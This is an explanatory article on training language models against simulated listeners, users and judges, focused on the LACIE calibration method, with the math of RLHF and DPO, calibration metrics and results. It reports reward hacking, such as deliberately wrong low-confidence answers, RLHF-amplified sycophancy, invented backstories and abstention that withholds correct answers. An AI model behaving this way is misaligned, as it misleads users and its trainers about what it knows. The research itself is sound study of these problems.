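# Training language models with simulated interactions between models in place of human feedback

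## What a simulated partner is and why it is used in training

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude first train on a large body of text, then learn to converse largely from people's judgements of their replies. Training on simulated interactions replaces some of those people with a second language model. The second model plays a listener, user, teammate or judge, and its reactions become part of the signal from which the first model learns. Researchers have used the method mainly to teach models to sound as sure of an answer as the facts warrant and to change an answer only when there is reason to.

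*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a speaker model by passing its replies to a second model, the listener, which accepts or rejects them. For example, when asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the Coolio song "Gangsta's Paradise", Mistral-7B, a small open model, stated flatly before training that it was *I'm Your Woman*. The right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. The listener is prompted to ignore what it knows, and software removes the answer itself from the reply, so the listener has little except the phrasing to judge by. It returns a probability, and anything above a fixed threshold counts as acceptance. A program then compares the speaker's answer with an answer key, here the reference answers from TriviaQA, a public quiz collection. A wrong answer that the listener accepts gets the worst score, while a rejected wrong answer scores the same as an accepted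 right one. After training, Mistral-7B replied that it thought the film was a Batman movie but was not too sure. This is still wrong, but a listener that judges by tone will probably reject it.

To create training data, the procedure samples several replies to each question, scores each by whether it was right and whether it was accepted, and pairs a better reply with a worse one. No person reads the replies. People wrote the quiz questions and answers, but only once, and the same answer key works for any number of replies.

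### Training on human feedback

The usual procedure starts from pairs too, except that people do the choosing. An annotator sees two replies to one prompt and marks the better one, which makes a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives every reply a score r, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version,

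P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the scores up while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the ideal solution of that trade-off:

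π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)).

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes reply y, π(y) is the probability after training, and β measures how strongly training shifts these probabilities.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model without a reward model. Solving the last formula for r gives a reply's score as (1/β)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reply's score from the other's, so the training objective contains only the language model's own probabilities. Training on this objective raises the likelihood of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one. DPO needs only pairs of replies with the better one marked, and it works the same way whether a person or a program marked it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use DPO for their listener experiments.

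*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of human annotation as a reason to use synthetic dialogues. That cost is highest when a model has to learn from whole conversations, because reinforcement learning needs new ones with the current version of the model. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) estimates the cost of having a language model play the user. For 64 customer-service conversations on each of 1,000 prompts, the estimate is about $1,100 with Gemma-31B, an open model, and $3,600 with Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash. At five minutes per conversation, a person would need more than 5,300 hours to play the user in all 64,000.

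Human feedback can also reward the wrong thing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that models trained with human feedback match their confidence to their accuracy less well than their base models do, and who attributed this to preference data that favors assertive replies over hedged ones. By the formula above, even a modest preference for assertive replies can make them much more common. Suppose that half of the starting model's replies to a hard question are assertive and half are hedged, that both kinds are right equally often, and that annotators' preferences give assertive replies one extra point of reward. The assertive share then rises from 50% to 73% with β = 1, or to 88% with β = 2, though the model has learned nothing new about the question. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates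 positively with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's replies. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any bounded measure of a reply, so it is fairly safe to infer that it also applies to tone.

### Grader, partner, opponent

A grader differs from a simulated partner in that it scores a finished text against written principles and takes no part in the conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training with such a grader. The company found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback. It collected the ways real users push back, built synthetic scenarios from them, and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate instance of Claude then graded the replies against the company's constitution,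 which describes how the model should behave. Although the scenarios imitated users, the reward did not depend on how those users would have reacted to the replies.

A simulated partner accepts the model's answer, rejects it, asks again or acts on it, and the training procedure turns that reaction into a reward. A simulated opponent argues against the model. Two models may defend rival answers before a judge, or a discussion partner may try to talk the model out of its answer, as in persuasion-balanced training, which rewards the model for changing its answer only when it is right to do so. Training on simulated interactions includes training with a partner, and also training with an opponent when the reward comes from the conversation itself.

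In the τ-bench family of benchmarks, a language model plays a customer whose problem the agent under test must solve within company policy. The agent is scored on whether it completes the task, but the choice of customer model still affects that score. Jain and Sandhu kept the agent fixed, tried seven different models as the customer, and saw the agent's average score move by 15.2 points. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), more elaborate simulated users come with more elaborate rewards, from a single signal of task success for cooperative users to dedicated reward models for vague or emotional ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares two sources of reward, training small assistants on the simulator's own reward in some runs and on an external judge's in others.

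### The reaction and the answer key

The trivia exchange needs both the listener and the answer key. The table shows how each of the four outcomes is scored under the three possible rewards.

| Outcome | Listener's reaction only | Answer key only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | good | good | good |
| Right answer, rejected (false reject) | bad | good | bad |
| Wrong answer, accepted (false accept) | good | bad | worst |
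| Wrong answer, rejected | bad | bad | good |

Training needs both the answer key and the simulated listener to reward a model for sounding sure when it is right and hedging when it is wrong. Without the key, the model's best strategy is to get every answer accepted, so training would teach it to persuade. The listener cannot prevent this because it is deliberately not given the answer and, like an annotator who cannot check a reply, judges the reply by how it sounds. Without the listener, the reward would depend only on whether the answer is correct, not on how confidently the model states it.

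Training against an answer key can teach a model some caution even without a simulated listener. NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes rewarding the model for abstaining when it is uncertain. NVIDIA adjusted the size of that reward during training to balance accuracy against invented answers. The reward addresses whether the model should answer, but not how sure its answer should sound.

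Because it needs an answer key, the method is also limited to areas such as trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Advice about a marriage has no key, which is presumably why Anthropic's grader works from principles. Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish rewards that directly track correctness, such as a proof checker's, from rewards learned from preferences. A bias towards bad behaviour in the first kind means that somebody specified the check badly, while the second kind takes on whatever bias the raters had. If a simulated partner replaces the raters and there is no answer key, the reward takes on the partner's bias instead.

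### Measuring calibration

A speaker is well calibrated when the confidence its answers convey matches how often answers with that confidence are right. When there is a listener, that confidence is measured by induced confidence, the probability the listener assigns to an answer being right after reading it. If a listener assigns 70% to each of a hundred answers and seventy are right, the speaker has conveyed its reliability well.

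Suppose a speaker answers six questions. The induced confidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for its three right answers, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 for its three wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Three right and three wrong answers make nine such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in eight of them, and in the ninth it has 0.6 while the wrong answer has 0.7. AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

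Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, rather than how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It groups answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their average is 0.75 and three of the four answers are right, so the gap is zero. The lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.35, and neither answer is right, so the gap is 0.35. The unweighted error is the mean of the two gaps, 0.175. Weighting each bin by its number of answers would give 0.117, and this difference is one reason calibration errors from different papers are hard to compare. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use the unweighted form with up to nine bins and leave out replies in which the model declines to answer.

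A speaker can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Dividing all six confidences by ten leaves AUROC at 8/9 but raises the calibration error to about 0.44. A speaker that induces a confidence of 0.5 every time and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero, but its listener learns nothing about which answers to trust. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues count AUROC as a measure of calibration, but strictly it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a good result needs both separation and calibration.

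Their comparison run also shows how much the listener adds. Mistral-7B started with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Preference training on correctness alone raised it to 0.58, and training on correctness plus the listener's reaction raised it to 0.74. The calibration errors were 0.15, 0.16 and 0.12, respectively. The same listener model provided both the training signal and the measurements, so these figures show that the speaker learned to inform that listener, but not whether people benefit.

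### Origins

The idea of practising on an artificial user predates today's language models. In 2000, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert wrote about learning dialogue strategies automatically. In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues published an "agenda-based" simulator, a program that holds a user's goal and a stack of things still to say, for the early training of a spoken dialogue system. *ARGUS* (2026), a recent framework for user simulation, is also organised around an agenda. The idea of a speaker who plans for a listener comes from pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context. The philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975 the conventions that cooperative speakers follow, including truthfulness, and in 2012 Frank and Goodman formally modelled speakers and listeners who reason about each other. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues draw on that model but don't apply it directly, because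 its listeners choose from a fixed set of interpretations, whereas theirs can interpret the confidence of a reply in any way. The most recent precursor is AI feedback. Anthropic's 2022 work on constitutional AI had a model compare replies using written principles, which showed that preference pairs need not come from people.

### Use by developers in 2026

Some developers now routinely use simulated users to make training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. Language models first invent business domains, customer-service policies, tools and customers. For each combination of policy and customer, the pipeline then runs 16 conversations in which models play the agent, the customer and the environment. Another model judges the results, and the pipeline discards scenarios in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This produced 279,116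 conversations in 838 domains, compared with 15,588 in 5 domains for the preceding model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reuses the data and the recipe, with longer tasks.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, NVIDIA takes recorded successful conversations, picks out turns where the model is unsure what to do next, and rewards it for an action similar to the recorded one. These models do not learn from the simulated customer's opinion of the agent. NVIDIA still uses human preference data to train its reward model for general chat. Standard chat-based RLHF also made up the vast majority of Anthropic's alignment training at the time of Claude 4, according to the company's *Teaching Claude why*, which describes a newer mix of constitutional documents, high-quality chat data and varied training environments.

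None of these documents describes a reward that depends on whether a simulated listener believed an answer or a simulated opponent persuaded the model to abandon its answer. This is only weak evidence that developers do not use such rewards. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other leading models all describe synthetic data as central to their reinforcement learning for agents, but that the developers released neither the data nor a detailed description of how they made it.

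## Training a model to show the right confidence to a simulated listener

LACIE is short for "listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence". Explicit confidence is a number or a phrase such as "I'm very sure". Implicit confidence comes from tone and detail. For example, a model sounds as if it must know a film's title when it claims to remember seeing the film in the theatre. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often add invented backstories of this kind. Nobody has a complete list of what makes a reply sound sure, which is a good reason to measure confidence by a listener's reaction.

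### Collecting and judging the replies

The training data began with 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The base version of Mistral-7B, which has had no chat training, wrote ten replies to each, with enough randomness that both the answers and the tone varied. The prompt asked for one or two sentences reflecting the model's confidence and giving reasons for its answer. Asking for reasons lets the model include details and backstories that convey confidence implicitly.

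To check whether a reply was right, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a follow-up prompt to extract a short answer from it, usually one to three words. The prompt contains three worked examples. In one, the reply to a question about the number of planets is a link to an online survey, and the extracted answer is "NONE". A program then compared each extracted answer with every phrasing that TriviaQA lists as acceptable. The match had to be exact, so a right answer in an unlisted form counted as wrong.

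The listener, which was base Mistral-7B again, judged how sure the reply sounded. Its prompt begins "Pretend you know nothing about the world" and includes an instruction to accept an answer that sounds confident and reject any other. In the two examples that follow, both about who wrote *Paradise Lost*, a speaker who is 100% sure gets a yes and one who has no idea and guesses gets a no.

### Hiding the answer

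Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told the listener to ignore what it knew, but they noticed that it still gave a high probability to answers it would have produced itself. It also accepted most replies when the speaker and listener were the same model. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models tend to prefer their own output when evaluating text. Whether a language model accepts an answer depends on its whole prompt, and an instruction to ignore its knowledge does not cancel the effect of a familiar answer.

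Such a listener would have rejected few replies, leaving few training pairs in which one reply sounds sure and the other doesn't. The rejections it did make would have depended partly on how unfamiliar the answer was, so the speaker might have learned to give familiar answers rather than to hedge.

This is why the listener sees a placeholder where the answer stood. If the speaker says "I'm 100% sure that John Milton wrote *Paradise Lost*", the listener learns that the speaker is 100% sure who wrote it, but doesn't see the name. The deletion works by exact matching, so it can miss indirect clues. If the reply also mentions that the author wrote *Paradise Regained*, the listener can still work out the name. The published prompt also has a slot for the final answer after the reply. Presumably the placeholder fills that slot too, because otherwise the listener would still see the answer.

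The threshold for acceptance was 0.66, the median over the training replies, so about half of the replies counted as accepted and half as rejected. "Accepted" therefore means "sounds surer than a typical Mistral reply". A reply at 0.60 counted as rejected even though the listener leaned towards accepting it, and replies at 0.67 and 0.99 counted the same. The resulting data can teach a speaker to sound surer on some questions than on others, but they don't reward it for sounding 70% sure when it is right 70% of the time.

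### One question, four replies

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question "Who was the first Prime Minister of Australia?" The answer is Edmund Barton. Three of the replies below are adapted from theirs. The fourth is new, and the probabilities are made up.

| | Reply | Answer | Listener's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I'm very sure that it was Edmund Barton. | right | 0.90 | accepted |
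| B | Edmund Barton. Confidence: 25%. | right | 0.30 | rejected |
| C | It was Alfred Deakin. I know because I read his biography. | wrong | 0.85 | accepted |
| D | Maybe Alfred Deakin, but I'm guessing. | wrong | 0.15 | rejected |

A and D rank equally at the top, B comes next and C is last. Four replies make six possible pairs, but A and D are tied and form none. The other five all go into the training data:

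- **A over B.** Both replies name Barton, so only the tone differs. The pair teaches the speaker to sound sure when it is right.
- **D over C.** Both name Deakin, and the pair teaches the speaker to hedge when it is wrong.
- **A over C.** Both sound sure, so the pair teaches the right answer.
- **B over C.** A timid right answer beats a bold wrong one. This pair teaches correctness and caution together.
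- **D over B.** Both hedge, and the wrong answer wins.

Taken alone, the last pair teaches the model to prefer a wrong answer, because DPO will raise the likelihood of a reply naming Deakin relative to one naming Barton. LACIE includes the pair because B gives the right answer but makes the listener reject it. Training on correctness alone would use A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. LACIE keeps A over C and B over C, drops A over D and reverses B over D.

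Few real questions will produce all four outcomes. If Mistral gets a question right all ten times, the question can only supply pairs like A over B, and if it is wrong every time, only pairs like D over C. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues kept 2,757 pairs of each of the five kinds, the number available for the rarest, for a total of 13,785. With equal numbers, the data lean slightly towards caution, because the hedged reply wins in two of the three kinds that pair a sure reply with a hedged one. Right answers also win in two of the three kinds that pair a right reply with a wrong one. The lean towards caution comes from the team's deliberate choice to treat a false accept as the worst outcome. They acknowledge that this choice may not suit applications where usability matters more than safety.

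Under LACIE's ordering, a speaker could get the top rank on any question by deliberately giving a wrong answer and saying that it was wrong. This weakness matters less for DPO than for other training methods, because every reply in the fixed set of pairs comes from a model that was trying to answer and had not yet been trained this way. In reinforcement learning, the model would write new replies and be rewarded for them, so it would have many more chances to discover this strategy. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study rewards that depend on both correctness and stated confidence. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model that deliberately answers wrongly, or abstains, with low confidence because this gets more reward than trying to answer correctly. In their experiments, it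 arose on practical datasets when the reward was badly designed.

### What the speaker can learn from the pairs

At test time the speaker has no answer key, so it can hedge on the right questions only if something in its own processing distinguishes the ones it is likely to get wrong. To look for such a signal, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took 100 test questions that the trained Mistral-7B declined to answer and 100 that it answered. They asked the untrained model each question 40 times and counted the distinct answers. The untrained model gave noticeably more distinct answers to the questions that the trained model declined. The model was therefore already uncertain about these questions before training, and the pairs taught it to express that uncertainty.

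Training adjusts a set of added weights while the original weights stay frozen in compressed form. It runs for at most 250 steps and needs only two GPUs for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and four for the 70-billion-parameter model. At intervals, the team had the speaker answer held-out questions and used the listener's reactions to decide which version of the model to keep. The listener therefore affects the result through both the training pairs and this selection.

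According to the description of the set-up, Mistral-7B wrote the training replies for all the experiments, so its mistakes apparently taught the Llama3 models when to hedge. A 70-billion-parameter model can correctly answer many questions that Mistral-7B cannot, and some of the pairs would teach it to express doubt about those answers.

### Results with the simulated listener

The team tested the speakers on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions with the same Mistral-7B listener and averaged the results over three training runs. They report AUROC, calibration error, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the listener accepts). In the table, "correctness only" marks the comparison runs without a listener, and arrows go from the untrained model's result to the LACIE-trained model's.

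| Speaker | AUROC: untrained / correctness only / LACIE | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.54 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.55 | 1% → 25% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.58 → 0.50 | 14% → 29% |
| Llama3-8B, base | 0.57 / 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.37 | 13% → 35% |
| Llama3-8B, chat | 0.59 / 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.98 → 0.83 | 3% → 8% |
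| Llama3-70B, base | 0.53 / 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.58 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 13% → 33% |
| Llama3-70B, chat | 0.61 / 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 2% → 5% |

Across the three base models, LACIE raised AUROC by an average of 20.7 points (hundredths) and precision by 18, and lowered calibration error by 7.8. AUROC would be expected to improve much more than calibration error, because the training pairs record only whether a reply sounded surer than the median. LACIE's AUROC was also 13.3 points higher on average than with correctness-only training, so most of the gain depends on the listener. For the chat models the average lead was 11.7 points, but it came almost entirely from Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. On the chat version of Llama3-8B, correctness-only training did about as well as LACIE, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.11 against 0.12.

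Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared LACIE with a 2023 prompt by Tian and colleagues that asks a model to state a confidence score along with its answer and requires no training. For Mistral-7B, these scores gave an AUROC of 0.73, almost the same as base Mistral after LACIE, but they were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36 compared with 0.12. For Llama3-70B, the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.69 and a calibration error of 0.09. LACIE had a much better AUROC with the base version of that model (0.80), but with the chat version, the kind that people talk to, it reached only 0.70 and had a worse calibration error of 0.15. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that the prompted scores cluster near 0% and 100%, which can make calibration error look artificially low when a model is usually right. Even so, LACIE had only a small advantage over the prompt for the largest chat model. However,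 the prompt cannot change the tone of a reply that contains no number.

When Llama3-8B replaced the original listener, the trained Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.74, though its calibration error of 0.06 was the lowest of all the Mistral-7B base runs. The team concludes that LACIE is robust to the choice of listener, which seems a little generous given that about half of the AUROC gain disappeared. The team also varied the number of training questions from 2,000 to 10,000. Precision mostly rose with more questions but levelled off towards the end, so more trivia questions would probably not have helped much.

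### Abstention or better wording

After training, base Mistral-7B gave no answer to a quarter of the questions, typically replying that it did not know. The reported rate before training is 0.8%, although the untrained model's accuracy (0.55 on all questions, 0.59 on those it answered) implies a rate nearer 7%. None of the training replies abstained, but training did favor hedged wrong answers over bold ones, and the model presumably extended that hedging to saying "I don't know".

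Abstention improves several of the scores even if the wording of the remaining answers does not change. When a model declines questions it would have got wrong, the listener has fewer wrong answers to accept, so precision rises. AUROC probably rises too. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues mention excluding abstentions only for calibration error, so AUROC may count an "I don't know" as a wrong answer with very low confidence, which is easy to rank below the right answers. For Mistral-7B, abstentions would then make up nearly half of all wrong replies. If the listener ranked every abstention below every right answer, an overall AUROC of 0.74 would mean an AUROC of only about 0.52 on the answers the model actually gave.

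The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much abstention reduced false accepts. The listener accepted 250 wrong answers from untrained Mistral-7B and 109 from the trained version, a drop of 141. The trained model declined about 253 questions. The untrained model had answered 33.4% of these correctly, so abstention kept about 168 wrong answers from the listener. The listener had accepted between 50% and 60% of the untrained model's wrong answers (this is a range because the published counts and accuracy figures don't quite agree). If it accepted these 168 at the same rate, abstention removed between 84 and 101 false accepts, or about two-thirds of the drop. The assumption is reasonable because the untrained model sounded almost equally sure whether it was right or wrong.

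The remaining third came from the questions that the model still answered. By the same estimate, the listener accepted about 30% fewer wrong answers to those questions and about 18% fewer right ones. So the wording became more informative, but much of the change was that the model sounded less sure in general.

Accuracy on answered questions supports this reading. For Mistral-7B, it hardly changed, from 0.59 before training to 0.60 after, while accuracy on all questions fell from 0.55 to 0.45. The model's knowledge was about the same, but it withheld more correct answers. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' table, accuracy fell for the Llama chat models, from 0.62 to 0.57 for the 8B model and from 0.74 to 0.73 for the 70B model, although they write that it improved.

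The best evidence for better wording comes from the chat version of Llama3-70B, which abstained on only 5% of questions after training. Even if all of those abstentions ranked below every right answer, AUROC on the rest would be about 0.64, still above the untrained model's 0.61. A reading of 100 replies from Mistral-7B also suggests better wording. The team labelled each reply without knowing whether the trained or untrained model had written it, and found that the trained model hedged more on wrong answers and added slightly more detail to right ones. The untrained model rarely hedged and never abstained.

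Some of the trained models' abstentions withheld answers that the models could have given. Mistral-7B had correctly answered a third of the questions it declined after training. For example, when asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the untrained model correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained one replied that it was not familiar with her work and asked for more information about the album. For base Llama3-70B, the untrained model had correctly answered 46.9% of the declined questions. This share may be high partly because Llama3-70B learned from Mistral-7B's mistakes.

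Abstention also makes recall, the share of right answers that the listener accepts, harder to interpret. Recall fell from 0.76 to 0.55 for base Mistral-7B, but it rose for base Llama3-70B, whose right answers the listener had mostly rejected before training. With a small group of human listeners, Mistral-7B's recall barely changed.

### Questions with popular wrong answers

The team also tested Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, without further training. Separate judge models scored each reply for truthfulness and informativeness. Truthfulness was 0.27 for the untrained model, 0.39 after training on correctness alone and 0.55 after LACIE. Informativeness was 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, respectively.

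TruthfulQA counts a refusal to answer as truthful, so abstention could also account for some of this gain. It should account for at most about a third, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that "I don't know" generally scores zero for informativeness, and informativeness fell by only 9 points while truthfulness rose by 28. The rest could come from better answers, or from wrong answers phrased more tentatively, which the judge models treated leniently. The scores do not separate these two, and the second would be a smaller achievement. The result still matters because TruthfulQA's questions differ a good deal from trivia, so what Mistral-7B learned about expressing doubt was not limited to one kind of question.

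### Tone and invented details

The trained model's confident answers can be rude. Asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that its confident replies often stress how easy or obvious the question is. This follows from the reward, since the listener accepts answers that sound sure, and dismissing a question as easy makes an answer sound sure. The reward doesn't account for politeness, and the team leaves combining calibration with politeness to later work.

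The invented backstories also remained. For the same question, the untrained model wrote that it was confident because it remembered reading about the event in school. LACIE should make such claims rarer in wrong answers, where they mislead the listener. In right answers, it rewards them if they help to win acceptance, even though they are just as false. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that a developer could penalise these statements when building the pairs, but that would require a way to detect them, and a listener model that judges only phrasing cannot do so.

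### A retest on newer models

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), a group in Singapore, later retrained LACIE as a comparison for their own method in *ConfTuner*. They built the pairs from HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, and used newer chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets, and asked them to state their confidence as a percentage. The figures below are averages over the five datasets.

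| Speaker | AUROC, untrained → LACIE | Calibration error, untrained → LACIE | AUROC with "high", "medium" or "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.52 → 0.53 |

These gains of 3 to 6 points in AUROC are much smaller than those in the original experiments. When the models had to choose between the words "high", "medium" and "low" instead of giving a percentage, AUROC fell for two of the three models and rose by just over a point for the third. Accuracy on TriviaQA also fell, from 74% to 54% for Llama and from 63% to 52% for Ministral, but barely changed for Qwen. Abstentions may explain part of the drop, but Li and colleagues do not report how often the models abstained.

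The retest is limited evidence about how well LACIE works, partly because researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. More importantly, it measured the confidence that the speaker stated, whereas LACIE trains the speaker for the confidence that a listener infers from the whole reply. A model could get better at conveying the right confidence through its replies without getting much better at stating it as a number. Li and colleagues also object that LACIE relies on a model to judge which replies sound confident, and they consider those judgements inaccurate. Their weak results for LACIE are consistent with that objection but do not test it, because they did not compare the listener's judgements with anyone else's.

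Li and colleagues' own method has no listener. It trains the model's stated percentage directly against the answer key with a scoring rule, and it reached average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.69 on the same models. It needed only 2,000 sampled replies and 4 minutes of training, compared with 100,000 replies and 26 minutes for LACIE. They also asked their Llama model, which they had trained only on percentages, to express its uncertainty in ordinary language. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated how confident each reply sounded. Average AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model, and calibration error was 0.15 compared with 0.19. A model can thus learn to hedge more accurately in words without training on a listener, at least when the prompt asks it to express its doubts. They did not run LACIE through this test, although it is the closest of their tests to what LACIE trains a model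 to do.

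## Choosing the payoff for stated confidence

A speaker trained for reward does best to sound sure only when its answer is likely enough to be right, and the payoffs set that threshold. Suppose the listener accepts every answer that sounds sure and rejects every hedged one. The speaker earns 1 when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, 0 when it rejects a right answer, and −1 when it accepts a wrong one. For an answer with probability p of being right, sounding sure earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while hedging earns 1 − p. Sounding sure therefore earns more only when p is above 2/3.

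More generally, let G be the gain from acceptance when the answer is right, meaning the payoff for a right answer accepted minus the payoff for a right answer rejected. Let L be the loss from acceptance when the answer is wrong, meaning the payoff for a wrong answer rejected minus the payoff for a wrong answer accepted. Sounding sure pays when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which gives

p > L / (G + L).

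In the example, G is 1 and L is 2. If both kinds of error earn 0, G and L are equal and the threshold falls to 1/2. A threshold of 0.9 requires L to be nine times G.

These payoffs are only an illustration, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rank the four outcomes but give them no numerical values. They rank the two good outcomes equally and a false accept below a false reject, so L must exceed G. Any payoffs that fit this ranking give a threshold above 1/2, but it could be 0.51 or 0.99. DPO uses no payoffs either, so in LACIE the mix of training pairs sets the threshold.

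Payoffs that set the threshold at 2/3 can still reward the speaker for answering wrongly on purpose. As under LACIE's order, a deliberately wrong answer with a hedge gets the top payoff, here 1, while an honest attempt with a 2/3 chance of being right earns 1/3 on average. Other payoffs keep the threshold at 2/3 and remove this incentive: 1 for a right answer accepted, −2 for a wrong answer accepted, and 0 for anything the listener rejects. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz with the same structure, which Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 2/3, a wrong answer earns −2, as in the payoffs above.

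### Scoring a stated probability

A single threshold doesn't reward the speaker for distinguishing an answer that is 70% likely to be right from one that is 95% likely. Listeners may need this distinction because a doctor choosing a treatment requires more certainty than someone choosing a film. If the speaker conveys a probability, each listener can apply their own threshold.

A proper scoring rule is a reward for stated probabilities under which nobody can expect to do better than by reporting the true chance. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. The Brier score, for example, penalises a stated confidence c by (1 − c)² if the answer is right and by c² if it is wrong. A speaker that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9, it expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. For any p and c,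 the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The speaker cannot avoid the first term, which comes from its uncertainty about the answer. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when c equals p.

If the penalty were the distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring, the same speaker would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. It would therefore do best to claim certainty about everything it thought more likely right than wrong.

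The logarithmic score, which rewards ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rescaled version for a game with four-choice questions. At 90% confidence, a model gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. Stating 99% instead of 90% raises the model's expected score only if it has more than about a 96% chance of being right.

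REHEARSE involves no training. The model plays 50 rounds, and the record of its answers, confidences and scores then goes into the prompt for new questions, along with an instruction to think step by step. Average calibration error over four models and three datasets fell from 0.31 to 0.13. The instruction alone reduced it to 0.17 and the game record alone to 0.28, so most of the improvement came from the step-by-step reasoning.

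### Keeping the model's answers accurate

A proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence but not right answers. Under the Brier score, a wrong answer with zero confidence gets the same zero penalty as a right answer with full confidence, and it is far easier to produce. Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small open models to give an answer and a confidence, and compared reward functions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B. "Expected reward" is the model's average reward if it has probability p of being right and reports p.

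| Reward | Expected reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA with evidence removed: easy / hard | Accuracy, DeepMath: easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, confidence ignored | p | 63% / 21% | 53% |
| Brier score only | −p(1 − p) | 0% / 0% | 0% |
| 1 if right, minus Brier penalty | p² | 63% / 20% | 51% |
| 1 if right, minus twice the Brier penalty | p(2p − 1) | 53% / 10% | 0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | p + (1 − p)ln(1 − p) | 61% / 19% | 33% |

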